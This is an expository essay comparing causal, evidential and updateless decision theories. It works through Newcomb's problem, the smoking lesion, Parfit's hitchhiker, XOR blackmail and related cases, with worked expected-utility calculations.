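# Updatelessness, dynamic inconsistency and coordination with similar agents as motivations for non-causal decision theories

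## Causal and evidential decision theory and the cases that divide them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is uncertain what will follow from her choice. Its two main schools are causal decision theory (CDT), the view that she should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences, and evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that she should choose the act that would be the best news to learn she had performed. An act is usually good news because of what it causes, so the two theories rarely disagree outside thought experiments.

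A smaller group of writers rejects both. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed an early version of updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent follows the policy that is best according to the probabilities she held before observing anything. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares defended the theory of that name (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anything runs or models it. Two complaints about the older theories motivate these views. One is that a follower of CDT or EDT can foresee herself making a choice she already regards as a mistake. The other is that two followers of CDT who reason in exactly the same way fail to cooperate, even when both would gain from it.

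### Expected utility, policies and priors

All these theories rank options by expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely. Taking her umbrella has a utility of 5 whatever the weather, because she stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not. The expected utility of taking it is therefore 5, and that of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

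Taking the umbrella and leaving it are acts, which are things she can do when the time comes. Suppose she first checks a forecast that is right 90% of the time in both wet and dry weather. Her prior, the probability of rain she holds before seeing the forecast, is 60%. Her posterior, the probability she holds after seeing it, is about 14% if the forecast is dry and about 93% if it is wet. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to everything she might observe, and she has four to choose from.

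| Policy | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|
| Take the umbrella only if the forecast is for rain | 6.5 |
| Always take it | 5 |
| Always leave it | 4 |
| Take it only if the forecast is dry | 2.5 |

If she ignored policies, waited for the forecast and then picked the better act by her posterior, she would do what the best policy prescribes. After a dry forecast, leaving the umbrella is worth about 8.6, against 5 for taking it. After a wet forecast, leaving it is worth about 0.7. The two methods agree because a policy's value by the prior is the sum of what it yields under each forecast, weighted by the chance of that forecast, so the best policy is the one that does best under each forecast taken separately. This assumes that what she would do after one forecast makes no difference to how she fares after the other, or to which forecast she receives. The assumption is safe when the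 forecaster predicts the weather, but much less safe when the forecaster predicts what the walker will do.

### Two ways of supposing an act

The dispute between CDT and EDT is over how to interpret "how probable that outcome is if she performs the act". Both sides agree that the probabilities must vary with the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, and concludes that he should not study. He treats the result as fixed, when studying changes his chances of passing. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives figures for a similar case. The student has a 90% chance of passing if he studies and a 20% chance if he doesn't. He assigns a utility of 1 to studying and passing, −8 to studying and failing, 5 to passing without studying and −2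 to failing without studying. The expected utility is then 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying.

Studying causes passing and is also evidence of passing, so the example does not show which of the two relations matters. Evidential decision theorists go by the evidence. For an act A with possible outcomes O₁ to Oₙ, they calculate

EDT value of A = P(O₁ | A) × U(O₁) + … + P(Oₙ | A) × U(Oₙ)

Here U(O) is the utility of an outcome and P(O | A) is the ordinary conditional probability, P(O and A) divided by P(A). It is the confidence the agent would have in O on learning that she had done A. Causal decision theorists put a different probability in the same place:

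CDT value of A = P(A > O₁) × U(O₁) + … + P(A > Oₙ) × U(Oₙ)

The expression A > O stands for "if I were to do A, O would come about". Stalnaker (1980) proposed this formula in *Letter to David Lewis*, a note he wrote in May 1972. Gibbard and Harper (1981) built on the same idea in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, starting from the observation that a person weighing a major decision sensibly asks, for each act, what would happen if he performed it.

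The two probabilities correspond to two ways of supposing something. The textbook illustrates them with the German nuclear programme of the Second World War. If Germany did in fact have nuclear weapons in 1944, we infer that something stopped Hitler from using them, perhaps sabotage, because we know he never did. If Germany had acquired them, he would probably have used them, and the war might have ended differently. In the first case, we add a fact to what we already believe and adjust the rest to fit, which is what conditional probability does. In the second, we change history at one point and let events run on from there, which is the kind of supposition CDT needs.

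Causal decision theorists have since restated their formula in several ways, partly because some of the conditionals it uses may have no truth value. For example, there may be no fact about how a coin would have landed if somebody had tossed it. David Lewis's version avoids these conditionals. The agent divides her confidence among hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend causally on her acts, and averages the utility of each act over those hypotheses. The versions give the same answer in the cases below.

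### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that separates the two theories most sharply, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice, putting $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and leaving it empty if the forecast was two-boxing. The predictor's forecasts are right 99% of the time. The agent knows all this, and the contents of the boxes can no longer change.

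| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let a dollar count as one unit of utility. By the EDT formula:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an evidential decision theorist takes one box, which has a much higher expected value by her calculation. She would still do so with any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

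The 99% figure does not appear in the causal formula. The agent's choice cannot alter what is in the opaque box, so the probability p that it holds the million is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of p.

Because p makes no difference, the causal decision theorist can also argue from dominance, without using probabilities. One act dominates another if it has a better outcome in every possible state of the world. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing because the lower row of the table is $1,000 better in each column. Nozick illustrated the argument with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. She will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty. The agent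 knows this without hearing from her, so the causal decision theorist concludes that the agent should take both.

The dominance argument depends on how one labels the columns. If the labels are "prediction right" and "prediction wrong", one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither row dominates. A causal decision theorist will reply that whether the prediction is right depends on what the agent does now, which disqualifies it as a column, just as passing the exam was disqualified for the student. But an evidential decision theorist can make the same complaint about the original table, since the agent's choice is excellent evidence about which column she is in. As Yudkowsky and Soares observe, each way of supposing an act has its own notion of dominance. The friend's advice is harder for an evidential decision theorist to dismiss, because she has to concede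 that she would take both boxes herself if she could see inside.

Causal decision theorists object that one-boxing treats a symptom of a full box as a reason to take only that box. Stalnaker wrote of such evidence that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for acting. Some one-boxers appeal to the limiting case, in which the predictor never errs and the choice seems to be between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Causal decision theorists such as Howard Sobel reject this argument because, even then, an agent who took one box would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both. One-boxers leave richer on average, but philosophers disagree about whether that counts in favour of their choice.

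Decision theorists favour taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem by a wider margin than philosophers in general. According to the *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 39% of the professional philosophers who answered favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. Of the 48 decision theorists among them, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one.

### The smoking lesion

Much of the case against EDT has rested on medical examples with the same structure. When the link between smoking and cancer became widely known in the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that a genetic disposition caused both the desire to smoke and the disease. The companies were wrong, but philosophers borrowed the idea. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without the lesion. Smoking itself is harmless.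 The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion, and she values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000.

To keep the arithmetic simple, let everyone who smokes have the lesion and everyone who refrains lack it. The conditional probability of cancer is then 99% given smoking and 1% given refraining, and the EDT values are the ones from Newcomb's problem again:

Refrain: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

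Smoke: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore seems to require her to give up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence of a disease that she will or will not get regardless. Under CDT, she should smoke, because her chance of cancer is the same either way and smoking is worth $1,000 more than abstaining. Most people's intuitions agree with CDT here. EDT favours abstaining even when the correlation is imperfect, as in the textbook's milder example, where the chance of cancer is 80% for smokers and 20% for others.

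Ellery Eells and other defenders of EDT answer with the "tickle defence": the lesion leads a person to smoke by giving her an urge to smoke, and once she has noticed whether she feels the urge, her choice is no further evidence about the lesion, so she may as well smoke. But the same reasoning makes EDT favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the agent knows her own beliefs and desires well enough, because these influence both her choice and the prediction. The defence also assumes more self-knowledge than many agents have. For agents who cannot detect the urge, *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* replies that most smokers smoke because they feel like it, so someone who decides by working through a decision theory learns little from her choice about whether she has the lesion. If the lesion did affect how people reason about decision theory, it would be relevant in the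 same way as the prediction in Newcomb's problem, and refraining would seem less silly.

Yudkowsky and Soares aren't trying to defend EDT, but they think the smoking lesion example is unfair to it. If everyone in a population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not correlate with the lesion. The example therefore requires an agent who doesn't know that the rest of her population decides differently from her. They recommend dropping the example, and it seems to be weaker evidence against EDT than its fame suggests.

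Their own "cosmic ray" problem involves no hidden urge. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes her brain and makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, after which she needs a $1,000 hospital check. If she is almost sure that she will take the $1, then taking the $100 would be strong evidence of a cosmic ray, and so of a net loss of $900. Under EDT she therefore takes the $1, which confirms her expectation. An agent who expected from the start to take the $100 would take it, so the trouble arises only for someone who starts with an odd opinion of herself. Still, it is awkward for a theory of rational choice if such an opinion can lead an agent to give up $99.

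### Two questions to keep apart

With the figures above, Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion are the same problem under both EDT and CDT. Anyone who wants to take one box and also smoke needs a reason to treat the predictor differently from the lesion. FDT provides one by letting the predictor's model of the agent vary with her choice while holding the lesion fixed.

The dispute between CDT and EDT is separate from the choice between priors and posteriors. In Newcomb's problem, the agent observes nothing between learning the rules and choosing, so she has no new information to use or set aside. Standard CDT and EDT are both updateful, meaning that they rank acts by probabilities updated on what the agent has observed, whereas an updateless theory ranks policies by the prior. Updatelessness is compatible with different views about what varies with a choice. *Smoking Lesion Steelman*,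 for instance, considers an updateless version of EDT. FDT differs from CDT both in how it handles observations and in what it lets vary with the decision.

So an agent must settle two separate questions. The first is whether to choose by her prior or by the probabilities she holds after observing her situation. The second is what else she should suppose would be different if she chose differently. This could be only what her choice would cause, everything it would be evidence for, or whatever depends on the same reasoning as her choice does.

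## Dynamic inconsistency: when the best plan is one you will not carry out

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if her best plan, judged beforehand, includes an act that she will judge wrong when the time comes. A plan here is a policy for a series of choices. She uses the same theory of choice both times, first to rank whole plans and later to rank the acts still open to her. When she comes to act, the theory ranks another act above the one her plan prescribes. This can happen without any mistake in her reasoning, and she can often foresee it.

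A person can change her mind without being dynamically inconsistent. Someone who arranges a picnic and cancels it when it rains is consistent, because her best plan already included cancelling in the rain.

### Changing tastes and fixed tastes

The most familiar cases involve impatience. The HET Website's *Varying Time Preference* notes that economists often credit Robert Strotz with identifying the problem in 1956. Under hyperbolic discounting, a delay matters more to a person when it starts now than when it starts in the distant future. Collins's *Time preference* models this by multiplying the value of anything that isn't immediate by a factor β, and by a further factor δ for each period of waiting. Suppose β is 0.8, δ is 1 and each period is a week. An agent who can have $100 today or $110 next week compares 100 with 0.8 × 110 = 88 and takes the $100. If she can have $100 in ten weeks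 or $110 in eleven, she compares 80 with 88 and plans to wait for the $110. But after ten weeks the $100 is immediate, and she will take it if she is still free to choose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a worker with the same problem, who always means to save for retirement but prefers one more trivial indulgence at each opportunity. Not every apparent reversal is like this. In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who wants wine today but would rather have none in ten days, because she expects to drink some the day before that. In ten days she will still agree that she should go without, so she will not want to abandon her plan.

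In the $100 example, the agent's discounting rule never changes, but her ranking of two dated payments does. Followers of CDT and EDT can be dynamically inconsistent even if their ranking of outcomes stays the same. This can happen because the agent learns something between making the plan and acting on it, or because she can no longer influence a prediction. Only inconsistency with a fixed ranking of outcomes matters when choosing between decision theories, because impatience is part of what an agent wants, and a decision theory takes her wants as given.

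Newcomb's problem contains an example. Suppose the predictor will scan the agent's brain on Friday and the agent will choose between the boxes on Saturday. On Thursday, a causal decision theorist can still affect the prediction. If she irrevocably binds herself to taking one box, she causes the predictor to put the million in it with a probability of 99%, which is worth $990,000. If she doesn't, she expects to take both boxes and get $11,000 on average. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the commitment. Without it, she will take both boxes on Saturday, because her choice can no longer affect what they contain. An evidential decision theorist favours one box on both days, so she doesn't have this problem.

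### Parfit's hitchhiker

Both theories do badly in a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy and will leave a liar behind. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

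| | Driver believes her | Driver doesn't believe her |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would pay on arrival | Loses $1,000 | Loses $1,000,000 |
| Agent would not pay on arrival | Loses nothing | Loses $1,000,000 |

Suppose the driver is equally reliable with honest and dishonest passengers. The expected losses are then

Would pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Would not pay: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

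Being someone who would pay is better by $979,010. The driver doesn't need to predict well, since any accuracy above about 50.03% gives the same ranking.

Now suppose the agent has reached the city. If she follows CDT, she reasons that paying will make her $1,000 poorer and have no other effect, because the driver can't take her back to the desert. If she follows EDT, she reasons that she already knows she is safe, so learning that she had paid would be bad news. Neither agent pays, and both could work this out in the desert. So neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves them there. Either agent would gladly have committed herself to paying if she'd had a way to do so.

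A lie detector responds to what the passenger believes about herself, so someone who sincerely but wrongly expected to pay would get the ride and then not pay. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out by assuming that their agents are clever enough to know what they will do, which in effect makes the driver a predictor. The passenger might also want to keep her promise or feel grateful to the driver. If she would rather lose $1,000 than cheat the person who saved her life, her payoffs differ from those in the table, and she should pay under both CDT and EDT. The problem arises for agents who care only about survival and money.

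### Transparent boxes

Removing the moral element produces the transparent Newcomb problem, in which the agent can see into both boxes. One always contains $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when both boxes are full. Yudkowsky and Soares take the case from Gary Drescher's work, though an earlier version appears in Gibbard and Harper's paper.

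An agent who sees two full boxes has $1,001,000 in front of her if she takes both and $1,000,000 if she takes one. She is certain of these amounts, so the causal and evidential values of each act are the same, and followers of both theories take both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time will therefore seldom give them two full boxes to look at. If everyone takes the $1,000 when the other box turns out to be empty, the averages are

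Would leave the $1,000 on seeing both full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Would take both on seeing both full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The difference is $979,010, the same as in the desert. The driver and the predictor each give the agent something worth $1,000,000 if they expect her to give up $1,000 afterwards. Yet many people think that the hitchhiker should pay and that the agent with two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this may be because the rescue has moral overtones, or because dying in the desert is more vivid than money in a box. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to how a story is told deserve little trust. This counts as much against the intuition that the hitchhiker should pay as against the intuition that one should take both boxes.

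EDT recommends taking one box when the agent can't see inside and two when she can. An evidential decision theorist would therefore pay for a blindfold, provided the predictor took it into account. With the blindfold on, she would face the ordinary Newcomb's problem, take one box and probably find the million. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) explain the contrast between the theories by when the agent loses control over the contents of the box. A causal decision theorist loses control when the predictor makes its observations, since nothing the agent does afterwards can affect the prediction. An evidential decision theorist keeps a kind of control until she sees the contents, because until then her choice is evidence about them. Each can defend departing from her plan by pointing to the event that occurred between planning and acting.

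### The termite letter

In one blackmail case, EDT is dynamically inconsistent and CDT is not. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who never lies finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the homeowner would pay if she received a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house has no termites and the homeowner will pay, or it has termites and she will refuse. The letter explains all this. Yudkowsky and Soares call the case XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or".

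If the letter arrives and the predictor is infallible, an evidential decision theorist pays. Paying would prove that she has no termites, so she would lose only $1,000, whereas refusing would prove that she has them, so she would lose $1,000,000. The predictor need not be infallible. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and the homeowner initially thought termites 10% likely, then once she has the letter, the chance of termites is about 0.1% if she pays and 92% if she refuses.

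Before any letter arrives, the same homeowner can compare two policies. Her policy affects who sends her letters, but it has no effect on insects and provides no evidence about them. With an infallible predictor and a 10% chance of termites, the expected losses are

Pay if a letter comes: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900

Refuse if a letter comes: 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

A homeowner whose policy is to pay gets the letter only when her house has no termites, so she hands over $1,000 for nothing. An evidential decision theorist would therefore give up to $900 beforehand to commit herself to refusing, but without that commitment she will pay the blackmailer when the letter arrives. A causal decision theorist plans to refuse and does refuse, because paying won't get rid of any termites.

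Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, regard the case as fatal to EDT, though they acknowledge that some readers will be tempted to pay. Among people who receive letters, those who pay are far better off than those who refuse, but this is because the predictor writes to payers with sound houses and to refusers with infested ones. Over all homeowners, the payers lose more. The case is also harder for EDT than the smoking lesion was, because the tickle defence doesn't help. The homeowner pays even if she knows her own beliefs and desires perfectly.

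CDT does worse with an ordinary threat. In another case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a blackmailer has a computer program that will publish damaging information about the agent, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 can stop it, so causal and evidential decision theorists both pay to avoid the larger loss. But the blackmailer predicts perfectly whether the agent would pay, and starts the program only if the agent would. Given the chance beforehand, both would therefore have bound themselves to refuse, and she would have left them alone. Even if she sometimes threatened people who would refuse, binding would be worthwhile as long as she did so less than 0.1% of the time.

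### Extracting money from a causal decision theorist

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist wins less than she could have. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two cases in which she loses money. In the "Adversarial Offer", a seller has two boxes priced at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not choose. Both believe the seller's predictions are 75% accurate.

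Whichever box the buyer chooses, it contains the $3 with a probability of only 25%. A purchase is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 on average, and an evidential decision theorist declines. A causal decision theorist relies on the opinions about the boxes that she holds before taking her own choice into account. Let p₁ and p₂ be her probabilities that the seller expected her to buy box 1 and box 2, and let p₀ be her probability that the seller expected her to buy neither. Then

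P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two add up to 1 + p₀, and at least one of them must be 50% or more. She therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box. She buys it, and immediately agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

The seller only needs to predict better than chance. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put $2.40 in the boxes instead of $3. A causal decision theorist then expects to gain at least $0.20 from buying one of the boxes, but loses $0.04 on average.

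Oesterheld and Conitzer also wanted a case in which the loss was certain, since the two schools disagree about how to calculate expectations. They added a choice before the sale, because a buyer who could pay to undo her purchase afterwards might foresee that she would return the box and so never buy it. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that she will buy a box on Tuesday if offered one, and on Monday she treats that purchase like any other event she might forecast. She expects it to lose her $0.25, so she pays the $0.20. She could have turned down both offers and kept all her money. This is a Dutch book, a set of transactions that guarantees a loss, spread over time.

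An evidential decision theorist who knew she would be following CDT on Tuesday would also pay on Monday, so CDT's Monday advice does not seem to be at fault. Oesterheld and Conitzer also argue that this inconsistency is harder to excuse than the hitchhiker's. The seller made her prediction before either choice, so the buyer does not lose influence over it between Monday and Tuesday, and she learns nothing about the boxes. The only change is that the purchase was a future act on Monday and is her present act on Tuesday.

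Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, replies that the argument relies on a poor version of CDT. On the version he prefers, an agent may choose an option only if it still looks best once she expects to take it. None of the buyer's options on Tuesday passes this test. If she expects to buy either box, the other looks better, and if she expects to buy neither, both look worth buying. She should therefore remain undecided, and something other than rational choice, perhaps a quirk of her brain, will determine what she does. If the seller can't predict what that will be, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday.

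Oesterheld and Conitzer want a theory that also works for predictable agents, such as a computer program whose code the seller has read. If the seller can foresee how the indecision will end, Schwarz thinks that declining is intuitively better than buying, though he can understand someone who says that rationality doesn't settle the question. His reply is persuasive against the claim that every version of CDT endorses buying a box, but his own version offers little guidance to a buyer whose choice the seller can predict. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes another sequence that is a problem for EDT, in which it predictably does worse than CDT.

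### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

An agent who faces a series of choices can approach them in three ways. A naive agent picks the plan that looks best now without asking whether she will stick to it, takes the first step, and then chooses afresh. A sophisticated agent predicts what she will do later, working backwards from the final choice, and takes the best first step given that prediction. A resolute agent picks the best plan and carries it out, including any step she would not have chosen on its own merits. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the idea of resolute choice in a 1990 book.

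If the impatient worker is naive, she plans every month to begin saving next month. If she is sophisticated, she expects to give in and might join a scheme that deducts money from her pay and penalises withdrawals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the older example of Odysseus, who had his companions tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. If the worker is resolute, she saves as planned without needing such a scheme.

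A naive hitchhiker intends to pay but wouldn't once rescued, so her intention doesn't help her if the driver predicts her behaviour and not just her sincerity. A sophisticated hitchhiker knows that she wouldn't pay and looks for a way to bind herself. If there isn't one, her foresight doesn't help her survive. A resolute hitchhiker would pay, so the driver usually predicts this and rescues her.

With the opt-out offer, sophistication produces the sure loss, since the buyer pays on Monday because she correctly predicts what she will do on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a modified CDT on which she follows the plan she would have committed to on Monday. Turning down both offers is certain to leave her $0.20 better off than opting out, so she doesn't opt out. But she may still buy a box, because the seller has already made her prediction by Monday, and a plan to buy the more promising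 box looks profitable then for the same reason as it does on Tuesday. Resoluteness therefore saves her from a certain loss of $0.20 but may leave her with an expected loss of $0.25. Oesterheld and Conitzer also imagine that the buyer's wife makes the Monday decision from their joint account. If both spouses follow standard CDT, the wife pays the $0.20, and it is unclear what either of them should do under the modified theory.

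Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is the purest test of resolute choice. A billionaire will pay you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You will be paid hours before the time comes to drink, and you can keep the money whether you drink or not, so by then drinking would only make you ill. If you can foresee that you won't drink, it is hard to see how you could form the intention. McClennen and David Gauthier hold that being rational means deliberating in the way that serves you best overall, so someone who did well to adopt the plan should drink. Most philosophers agree that it is rational to resist temptations that build up gradually, as the worker's do, but many find it absurd that one should drink the toxin. The hitchhiker's case is closer to the toxin puzzle, because by the time she has to pay, she already has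 everything that paying could have gained her. This similarity doesn't settle whether she would be irrational to keep her money.

### Schwarz's test

The usual complaint about CDT is that an agent who follows it can't carry out her best plan. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz states the principle behind this complaint, which is that every rationally choosable plan is rationally implementable. A plan is choosable if someone who could settle the whole sequence of acts at once could rationally choose it, and implementable if the agent could rationally choose each act in the plan when she reaches it. He restricts the principle to short sequences in which the agent's desires are stable and she learns nothing relevant about the world between choices, which excludes cases like the transparent boxes.

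He tests the principle on a case adapted from Arif Ahmed. The agent faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected her to take one box. She can take one box, take both, or let a fair coin decide. The predictor always foresees which of these she chooses but can't foresee how the coin will land. Then, before seeing what she has won, she must bet on whether the prediction matched the number of boxes she took. If she bets that it did, she wins $25 if she is right and loses $75 if she is wrong, while if she bets that it didn't, she wins $75 or loses $25.

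| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on a match | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on a mismatch | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet on a match | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet on a mismatch | $175 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet on a match | $75 on average | −$25 on average |
| Coin, bet on a mismatch | $125 on average | $25 on average |

Suppose first that she can choose a whole plan. If she expects to take one box, she is confident that she is in the left-hand column, where taking two boxes and betting on a mismatch is best. If she expects to take two, she is confident that she is in the right-hand column, where taking one box and betting on a mismatch is best. Tossing the coin and betting on a mismatch is the only plan that still looks best when she expects to follow it. This plan is worth $75, because the two columns are then equally likely.

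If she makes the choices separately, she can do better. She takes one box, becomes certain that the predictor expected this, bets on a match and collects $125. Taking two boxes and betting on a match is also stable, meaning that she would have no reason to change course once she expected to do it, but it yields only $25. Under what Schwarz calls "best-equilibrium CDT", an agent should choose the best stable option. She should therefore toss the coin if she is choosing a plan but take one box if she is choosing an act, so the principle fails.

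Unlike the hitchhiker, this agent gains from being unable to bind herself. If she could settle both choices at once, she couldn't sincerely intend to take one box, and the predictor would have responded accordingly. Schwarz also considers "permissive CDT", which allows any option that still looks best when the agent expects to take it. This theory permits her to toss the coin and then bet on a mismatch, so she can carry out the plan. He proves that, given some technical assumptions, permissive CDT always satisfies the principle except in some odd cases where the agent can't foresee which of several equally good acts she will choose later. Apart from these cases, best-equilibrium CDT violates the principle only where the power to settle everything at once is bad news about what the predictor has done.

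Dmitri Gallow raised a harder case in the comments on Schwarz's post. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A predictor has forecast which box she will end up with, left that box empty, put $100 in the box after it and put an invoice for $100 in the box before it. Suppose the agent has taken A. If she is going to swap, the predictor has foreseen that she will end up with B, so A contains the invoice and B is empty. If she is going to keep A, then A is empty and B contains $100. In both cases B is worth $100 more than A, so according to CDT she should pay $60 for the swap. If the predictor is infallible, she ends up with an empty box and has lost $60. An evidential decision theorist keeps her first box and breaks even.

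Any plan that involves swapping is $60 worse than taking the final box at the outset, yet a causal decision theorist will swap whichever box she takes. In his later post on the case, Schwarz accepts that she should swap. He compares her to a two-boxer whom the predictor has given worse options, because someone who will swap finds the bill in her first box, while someone who won't finds it merely empty. The conflict between plan and act doesn't worry him because, on his version of CDT, she could not have settled on any of the three plans that don't involve swapping and would have remained undecided among them.

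## Choosing a policy by the prior

The hitchhiker knows which plan is best and lacks only a way to make herself follow it. An updateless agent does not need one. She ranks policies by her prior, before taking any observation into account, and then does whatever the best policy prescribes for what she has observed. In the city she pays the driver, because paying there is part of the best policy according to the probabilities she held in the desert. She need not have resolved to pay beforehand, or even have considered it.

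### The rule and when it agrees with updating

Write π for a policy and π(x) for the act it prescribes after observation x. If O₁ to Oₙ are the possible outcomes, then

Prior value of π = P(O₁ | π) × U(O₁) + … + P(Oₙ | π) × U(Oₙ)

The agent finds the policy with the highest prior value and, on observing x, performs the act it prescribes for x. Her observation doesn't change how she ranks the policies, but her act can still depend on it. For example, the walker's best policy was to take the umbrella only if the forecast was for rain, so an updateless walker needs to hear the forecast to follow it.

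As with acts, there are two ways to suppose a policy. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) uses ordinary conditional probability, which gives the evidential version of the rule. A causal decision theorist would instead use the probability that an outcome would occur if she followed π.

To compare the rule with updating, group the outcomes by what the agent observes before she acts:

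Prior value of π = P(x₁ | π) × V(x₁, π) + … + P(xₘ | π) × V(xₘ, π)

Here V(x, π) is the expected utility of following π, given that she has observed x. Now make two assumptions. Her policy makes no difference to how probable each observation is, so P(x | π) is simply P(x). And how she fares after observing x depends only on the act she performs then, so V(x, π) is simply V(x, π(x)). The sum becomes

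P(x₁) × V(x₁, π(x₁)) + … + P(xₘ) × V(xₘ, π(xₘ))

Each of her choices now appears in exactly one term, so she can maximise the sum by maximising each term separately. Because P(x) is a fixed positive number, it doesn't affect which act is best after x. The best policy therefore prescribes the act with the highest V(x, a), which is the expected utility of a under her probabilities after observing x. An agent who updates picks the same act. For the walker, the probability of a rain forecast is 58% and that of a dry forecast is 42%. The sum is 0.58 × 5 + 0.42 × 8.57, which gives the 6.5 in the earlier table.

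The result also holds for a series of choices, even though the agent's later choices can affect how she fares after x. AlephNeil (2010), in the LessWrong post *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, points out that an agent who forgets nothing can work backwards from her last choice, updating as usual, if every event is either her own act or a chance event with fixed probabilities.

Economists usually make these assumptions without comment. According to Hanany and Klibanoff, the main justification for Bayesian updating is that an agent who updates this way will later follow her plan. Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, pairs this property with "consequentialism", roughly the requirement that an agent's preferences after an observation ignore what would have happened after other possible observations. Expected utility with Bayesian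 updating normally satisfies both. When a predictor is involved, an agent may have to give one up. An agent who updates keeps consequentialism and loses consistency with her plan, and an updateless agent does the opposite.

The derivation fails when what happens after one observation depends on what the agent would do after another. In the hitchhiker's case, the probabilities in the sum vary with the policy, because what she would do in the city affects whether she gets there. AlephNeil says such problems contain "telepathic robots", which react to what the player would do in some situation whether or not she reaches it.

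*Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, gives an example with ordinary people, in which Alice threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her. Suppose a theft would cost her $1,000 and revenge would cost her another $1,000. Bob is a good judge of character, so he steals with probability 50% if she would let it go and 1% if she would retaliate. A policy of retaliating then costs her 0.01 × $2,000 = $20 on average, while a policy of letting it go costs her 0.5 × $1,000 = $500. Once Bob has stolen something, though, revenge only loses her another $1,000. In standard game theory, her threat is therefore not credible, because a strategy must be optimal at every point in the game, including points that the strategy makes unlikely. An updateless Alice retaliates anyway, because that policy had the lower expected cost before Bob chose whether to steal.

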